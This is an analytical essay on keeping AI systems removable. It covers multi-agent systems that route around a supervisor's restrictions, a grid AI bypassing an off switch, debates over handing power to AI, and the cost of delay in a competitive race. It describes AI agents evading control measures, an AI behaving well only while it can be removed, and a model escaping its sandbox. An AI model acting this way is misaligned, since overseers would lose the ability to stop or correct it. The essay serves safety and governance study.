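A restriction can remain in place after it has stopped having any effect. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, November 2026) examines this problem in groups of AI agents that learn and work together. Its example is a delivery company where separate groups of agents plan routes, check them, send out vehicles, and repair broken communication links. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. The checkers then learn to save good routes, and the repair agents learn to restore failed links. Deliveries become faster, and every agent stays within its role. But when the supervisor next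 withholds routes to a region, vehicles keep going there because a checker sends a saved route over a repaired link.

The supervisor could have prepared by adding a gate that lets a vehicle leave only with current permission for its region. Saved routes would then do no harm. Han and Boyle propose that some workable restriction must exist at every step of a system's growth, even if people have to replace one with another. A restriction J counts as workable if:

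Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Risk is the worst-case chance that the forbidden effect still happens, allowing for how the agents might adapt. Service is how much useful work continues. People choose the highest risk they will accept, ε, and the least service they need, u. With ε at 1% and u at 90%, some invented figures for the delivery company would be:

| Restriction | Risk | Service elsewhere | Workable? |
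|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes, before the agents learn | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withhold routes, after they learn | 30% | 95% | No |
| Gate on vehicles, after they learn | 0.5% | 92% | Yes |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | No |

Shutting everything down always keeps risk within the limit, but it also cuts off the service people need. If a full shutdown is the only restriction left, the company can't use it because the loss of service would be too great.

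Repairs create a conflict because an agent whose job is to restore broken links can't easily tell a fault from a link the supervisor cut on purpose. Han and Boyle suggest that repair agents should propose new links and that a separate process that the agents can't change should approve them. They also distinguish a restriction that works from one that people have good reason to trust. For example, if nobody recorded that one agent had passed its authority to another, the gate may still stop every vehicle, but the supervisor can't know that it will.

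One proposal is to keep a written record of what each restriction blocks, what it assumes about the agents and which changes should trigger a new check. The same proposal suggests separating the right to stop a system from the right to restart it, because stopping safely requires less evidence. A supervisor could close a region at once and explain later, but would need new evidence and independent approval to reopen it.

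Han and Boyle propose an experiment to test this but haven't run it. Researchers would start several copies of a group of agents from the same history, let the copies diverge in what they remember and how they delegate, and then give each copy the same order to restrict something. They would measure how often the forbidden effect still happened and how much useful work continued, before and after a restart. They would compare four ways of managing growth: pursuing performance alone, adding fixed gates, checking control at intervals, and requiring a tested replacement before an old restriction lapses. If all four performed equally well, a simple gate might be enough.

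Suppose the country's off switch cuts the grid AI's connection to the control rooms, but the AI later begins sending schedules directly to the power stations because this is faster. An inspector who only checked that the switch cut the connection would report that it worked. A full withdrawal test would reveal the other route if it ran long enough for the power stations to need new schedules. But Han and Boyle call a system reversible even if its knowledge and past effects remain, so passing their test wouldn't mean that people could undo what the AI had done.

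### Whether to hand over decisions

Some people think humanity should eventually hand its most important decisions to AI, a step they call handoff or handover. This can mean handing over decisions or handing over trust. Ministers who approve whatever an AI recommends have handed over decisions, though they may still be able to stop it. A country whose AI could seize power has handed over trust, even if ministers make every decision. A removability requirement allows people to hand over decisions if they can still take them back, but it forbids relying on trust alone.

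Matthew Adelstein, who writes about ethics and the long-term future, argues in an interview with the research organisation Forethought that handoff is the most likely route to a great future. He thinks permanently fixing humanity's present values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and that not aiming for any particular future would be barely better. He would rather build AIs that people trust to reflect on moral philosophy. The interview also discusses the possibility that digital minds could come to vastly outnumber humans and deserve political rights. Democratic principles might then support handoff, because leaving humans in charge would disenfranchise the majority.

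Keeping an AI removable does not by itself lock in anyone's values, because people who can change an AI's instructions can also change their minds, as societies did about slavery. They might refuse to improve, and Adelstein's argument is strongest if they would. But an AI with permanent power could also lock in a mistake forever. To avoid this, people would have to know that the AI was better at moral reasoning than they are, and the interview raises the question of whether they could tell. Fin Moorhouse, the interviewer, doubts that AIs can evaluate their own philosophy as well as the plan would require.

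They also discuss whether handoff should be reversible or whether humans should "tie ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus when he sailed past the Sirens. A binding commitment could prevent a future dictator from switching off an AI that protected people's rights, and two hostile countries might trust a treaty more if neither could dismiss the AI that enforced it. But Odysseus knew what the danger was, and his crew untied him once it had passed. A society that handed over power permanently would have to foresee every danger, including any flaw in the AI.

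Consent is another difficulty. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) asks what democracy would mean after a handover and at what point most of humanity would have agreed to it. An elected government could partly address this by holding a referendum, but a permanent handover would also bind people not yet born. If the handover were reversible, they could at least vote on whether to continue it.

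AI companies deny that they plan a handover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea in late November 2026. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that people could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most company leaders know that people don't want a handover but have nothing better to offer. Mowshowitz thinks the alternatives, other than not building superintelligence at all, are either worse or too unstable to last. The concern about instability applies to mandates and drills, because they work only if people keep paying for them through decades in which nothing goes wrong.

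### Whether an AI can earn an exemption

A compromise would keep an AI removable until it had earned people's trust. Its record would be the obvious evidence, but twenty years without a disaster would not rule out a risk as high as 14% a year, because a risk that high would still produce twenty clean years about 5% of the time. That calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. It could rise once people gave up the ability to remove the AI, because an AI with bad goals might behave well only while they could remove it.

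Better evidence might come from understanding how the AI works or proving facts about its goals. If people ever had such evidence, permanent removability would be harder to justify, since they would be paying for reserve stations and spare staff to guard against a danger they had ruled out. They could relax the requirement gradually, by holding fewer drills or keeping a smaller fallback, and reverse course if something surprised them, but they couldn't reverse a decision to give up the last means of removal.

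Rost doubts that people could govern a superintelligence properly even if it sincerely tried to keep to its role. In human institutions, one check can make up for weakness in another. A central bank may explain itself badly, for example, but still answer to legislators who can judge inflation for themselves and replace its governor. With a superintelligence, the checks would weaken together, because they all depend on overseers being able to judge its work. A single superintelligence would also be a single point of failure. Four of Rost's six standards fail because the AI is so much more capable than people. He thinks better institutions might solve two of these problems, the AI's growing scope and the single point of failure. The other two need new political theory to explain how power can be justified to people who can't follow the reasons for it, and how those people could control something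 so much more capable than they are.

Rost analyzes a single superintelligence and leaves open whether several with different goals could check one another. He also suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge the results. For a power grid, a withdrawal test meets this condition, because engineers can see whether the lights stay on without having to understand the AI's reasoning. Bounded deployment is less convincing for government, much of which allows no such test.

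### More time before superintelligence

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, ten years after its six authors think it would otherwise arrive in the scenario. The plan would slow research, make AI companies more open and spread power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control new AI chips and know where existing ones were, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The delay is meant to give researchers time to make AI safe and to keep the process reversible.

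Delaying superintelligence by ten years would allow several rounds of the power-grid tests, each including a winter. People could practise with weaker AIs, whose mistakes would probably do less harm, and build a fallback before they needed one. But the delay wouldn't stop people from becoming dependent on those weaker AIs. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Unless governments paid some of the others to keep their skills, few people could run essential services if they had to withdraw the AI.

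Delay also does not settle whether people should eventually hand over power. Teslo treats *AI 2040* as the most concrete account of a handover so far. The plan depends heavily on controlling chips, so if someone found a way to build a superintelligence on ordinary computers, it could arrive years before people had finished testing whether they could manage without it.

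## What removability costs in a competitive race

Testing at every stage whether people can manage without an AI costs money and delays the AI's benefits, and rivals may not bother. Spare capacity, such as reserve power stations and trained staff, costs money even in years when nobody uses it. Decisions that wait for a human take longer. People also have to give up some uses altogether because they could never safely withdraw the AI from them.

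The ten-region power grid shows roughly how large these costs can be. Delay cost that country about €1.5 billion one time, while reserve stations, staff and drills cost €350 million a year. If the country stopped at four regions, it would give up another €390 million a year. If engineers also had to approve every command, the AI would lose much of its advantage in matching supply to demand.

These losses are absolute, because nobody gets the benefits. Requiring removability also puts a developer or country at a relative disadvantage to rivals that skip the requirement. A neighbour of the same size that closed its reserve stations would save €350 million more each year. Spread over all the electricity the country uses, that is about 80 cents per megawatt-hour, or roughly 1% of a typical European wholesale price, so few factories would move abroad because of it.

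The harm from falling behind a rival depends on what the system is used for. If a rival finds a cancer drug first, patients everywhere can eventually take it, so delay does harm mostly by making them wait longer for treatment. In missile defence, the harm comes mostly from falling behind. Two countries that both wait a year are no weaker against each other, but a country that waits alone may be unable to defend itself.

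### How far behind a delay leaves a developer

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes in half its attempts, gives a rough way to price delay. Kinniment and colleagues found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If one developer stops and its rival doesn't, the rival pulls ahead by a factor of:

2^(months of delay ÷ 3.6)

| Delay | Doublings lost | Rival's time horizon, as a multiple of the delayed developer's |
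|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.1 | 1.07 |
| 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 |
| 3 years | 10 | About 1,000 |

The first row uses the length of OpenAI's pause in September 2026. If two developers both had AIs that could do tasks that take a person 27 hours, and one paused for 11 days, its rival's AI would reach 29-hour tasks in the meantime. After a one-year pause, the rival's AI could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

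However, a developer that pauses for 11 days loses only 11 days to its rivals if they all improve at the same speed, so the effect on the race depends on how close the rivals were to begin with. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, American developers could spend six months on tests and still be level. A one-year stage would put them six months behind, with a third of their rival's time horizon.

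Most of the tests that removability requires delay the use of an AI, not its development. A developer can keep training new models while a country tests an older one on its power grid. The developer doesn't fall behind in research, but the country ends up running a year-old AI. The country would lose far more if it had to repeat every test for each new model. It may not have to repeat withdrawal tests, because they mainly check the people and equipment that take over from the AI. Engineers who can run the grid without last year's AI can probably run it without this year's, provided the new one hasn't taken on more of their work. The country would still have to repeat any test of how the AI itself behaves.

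### Three assumptions behind the arithmetic

The table assumes, first, that the trend continues. The trend so far seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. With a 10% change either way, a one-year delay would reduce the time horizon by a factor of between 8 and 13. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the trend.

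Progress could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

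If the doubling time halved again, to 1.8 months, a one-year delay would put a developer behind by a factor of 100. The gap in time might then grow as well, because a developer that switches off its best AI loses its best researcher, while its rival keeps one that is improving.

The second assumption is that progress stops completely during the delay. In practice, a pause usually covers only part of a company's work. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources into safety when it paused frontier training in August 2026, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox. Staff can also improve algorithms and wait for faster chips during a pause. If half of normal progress continued through a one-year pause, the loss would be a factor of 3.2 instead of 10. But the developer could then jump ahead when it resumed, and people would have had no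 practice with the intermediate models.

The third assumption, that task length measures advantage, is the weakest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Both are tenfold increases, so the same multiple can represent very different amounts of progress.

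Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times what Google measured. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If Naam is right, a company that falls a year behind loses less in practice than the table suggests.

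A developer could lose more by keeping its system removable if the first to automate its research completely could keep its lead for good. Losing even 11 days might then decide the outcome between two close rivals, though it would make no difference to a developer two years behind.

### What companies have said about the cost

OpenAI says that its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases and that its pause in training and evaluation hurts its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The company has an interest in looking responsible, but it also has an interest in reassuring investors, so these statements are probably sincere. They don't show how much removability itself would set a company back, because most of the work concerned containing and monitoring models, and a company could do all of that and still sell an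 AI that its customers could never give up.

A government can delay one company and not another. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Customers waiting for approval could have bought from a competitor. That same month, a government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Restrictions on both companies would have reduced each one's disadvantage relative to the other, but left both at a disadvantage to their other competitors.

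The net delay from human approval is hard to measure because approval can also save time. Suppose a team's AI agent finishes a job in 20 hours without approval and 30 hours with it. Approval adds ten hours, but if the reviewer caught a mistake that would have taken two weeks to repair, the team has saved time overall. A fair measurement would need to include both the time added and the time saved, and the time saved depends on rare events.

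The cost of exit plans is similarly hard to isolate. The EU law that requires banks to have them also covers cyberattacks, incident reports and security tests, so a bank's total compliance bill would overstate the cost of being able to leave. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can measure what keeping one removable would cost. The four parts of that cost might be in quite different proportions from those in the power-grid example.

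### When removability helps a supplier compete

Buyers don't like being locked in to one supplier. In the early 1980s, IBM wanted a second source for the processor in its personal computers, so Intel let a rival, AMD, manufacture Intel's designs. Intel gave up some sales but won a customer that made its processors the industry standard. An AI company could attract cautious buyers in the same way by using common data formats and helping customers practise working without its product.

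The value of such a promise depends on the alternatives. When Intel released a much faster processor in 1985, it kept the design largely to itself, and computer makers bought it anyway. Buyers will probably pay for the ability to remove an AI when the competing AIs are about equally good. They may not insist on it if only one company has a superintelligence.

A buyer should pay no more for removability than the losses it expects to avoid. Suppose a hospital has a 5% chance each year of having to drop its AI supplier, which would cost it €10 million without an exit plan and €1 million with one. The plan is worth €450,000 a year to the hospital, so it should prefer a removable AI if the extra fees and lost performance cost less than that. But the hospital counts only its own losses. If its failure would overwhelm every other hospital in the region, the plan is worth more to the public than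 to the hospital, and the hospital will spend too little on it.

Avoided failures can also make up for slower growth. Imagine that one country keeps its AI removable and grows by 4% a year. Its rival skips the requirement and grows by 5%, but has a 3% chance each year of a fault that permanently halves its economy. The first country can remove its AI in time if the same thing happens. After ten years:

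| | Keeps its AI removable | Skips the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy on average (start = 100) | 148 | 140 |
| Size if no fault occurs | 148 | 163 |
| Chance that no fault occurs | – | 74% |

The cautious country does better on average, but it has a 74% chance of falling behind for the whole decade. In that case, its voters would see a precaution that had set the country back and apparently achieved nothing.

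### Deaths during a delay

Some critics worry far more about the lives lost to delay than about falling behind competitors. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching a superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. If a superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, an 11-day delay in launching it would result in 1.9 million deaths, and a year's delay would result in 62 million.

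Bostrom begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence ended ageing, everyone might face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

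This holds for any x below about 97%. That figure is a break-even point, not advice to accept such a risk. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin between dying at once and doubling their remaining years, and later versions of the model allow for this risk aversion. The result also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If people gained only 20 extra years, the break-even point would fall to 33%.

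Delaying launch gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but some people who could have benefited die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, one person in 40 (2.5%) dies each year before launch. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 18%. If the risk starts at 1%, no one-year delay is worthwhile, because even eliminating the risk would not make up for the deaths during that year.

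This probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of people die each year. That is lower than the one in 40 you might infer from a remaining life of 40 years, because most people are young and most deaths come late. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20% to 19.4%.

Bostrom's argument allows for some delay. He expects safety research to move fastest just after developers first have a system capable enough to matter, because they can then test the system itself. For many of the settings he tries, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Withdrawal tests could take place during such a pause, as long as the stages were short.

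Removability could justify a longer delay. If a launch had a 20% chance of going badly wrong, and people who had prepared could remove the AI in three-quarters of those cases, the risk of catastrophe would fall to 5%. By Bostrom's reckoning, that reduction would be worth a delay of nearly seven years, or well over a decade at today's death rate. The three-quarters figure is invented, and it would be far too high for an AI that hid its faults until nobody could stop it.

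Waiting also leads to fewer deaths if people can use a superintelligence for some things in the meantime. Bostrom says that if an anti-ageing treatment were coming even without a full launch, waiting as long as 50 years might make sense, because most people would live to see the launch. A removable AI that did only medical research could perhaps supply such a treatment.

The main reply to the case for speed is that a fatal mistake would also prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom says he deliberately leaves them out. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that other important factors would bear on which timeline is best overall. In 2003 he showed that when future generations count, even very long delays can be right if they make extinction less likely. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that rate could continue for a million years,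 cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 1.3 trillion lives on average, compared with 62 million lives lost during a year's delay. Philosophers disagree about whether people who may never exist should count this way. Those who think they shouldn't can still favour delay, but only for as long as it protects people alive now.

Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom as mostly supporting a rush and calls this kind of position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's model implies that older people should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less time to wait, but Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

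### Why rivals might all skip the requirement

Competition can lead both sides to drop a precaution that both would like to keep. Suppose two countries would each gain 100 from an AI. Keeping it removable costs 20. If only one country skips the requirement, it takes 30 from the other by moving faster. And each AI that people can't remove exposes both countries to an average loss of 25, because a disaster would cross borders. One country's result is then:

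| | Its rival keeps AI removable | Its rival skips the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its AI removable | 80 | 25 |
| It skips the requirement | 105 | 50 |

Each country gains 25 by skipping removability, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and end up with 50 instead of 80. A shared rule would get them to 80 by removing the relative cost of 30, but not to 100, because the absolute cost of 20 would remain. If an irremovable AI endangered mainly its own country, at an average loss of more than 50, each country would keep its AI removable without any agreement.

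A company can also make its caution conditional. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's safety framework that let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company has such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their requirements. But the clause can also deter companies from being the first to do so. If a country knows its rival will copy it, it expects skipping to bring 50 rather than 105, which is worse than the 80 it already gets. This works only if each side can quickly see what the other is doing, and if a lapse does no lasting harm before the other side responds.

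### Shared rules and what they would leave unpaid

OpenAI now wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the company argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, but it hasn't decided where to set the first limit or how developers would pass the check. OpenAI has also promised to work for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. The rules could be sound even though a leading company has a commercial reason to favor ones that keep rivals from catching up.

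The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Because these companies compete with one another, the shared deadlines reduce what each loses by complying. But the deadlines don't bind Chinese rivals, and any company can leave the accord. An auditor checking internal controls also may not ask whether a hospital could manage without the company's product.

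Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could reach further, since the G20 includes both the United States and China. It would at least give rivals a common statement that people must be able to step in. But G20 declarations aren't normally binding, and a country could sign this one without paying for any reserve power stations.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were together worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

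The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years and would no longer be monitored. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems, which might take decades.

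Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would forgo beneficial AI, give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They also accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. Bostrom warns that a pause could push work into secret or military projects, that countries could fall out over accusations of cheating, and that a temporary halt could become permanent.

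If every country complied, this treaty would remove nearly all of the competitive disadvantage, but everyone would forgo all the benefits of a superintelligence, removable or not. A milder treaty could allow a superintelligence wherever people had a tested fallback. That would give up fewer benefits but be harder to police. Inspectors can count chips, but to check a fallback they would have to watch a country run its power grid and hospitals without AI, and few governments would let a rival see how long they could last. They might accept a neutral inspector who reported only a pass or a fail. But a country could pass and then dismiss its spare engineers, so the inspector would have to keep coming back for as long as the AI was in use.
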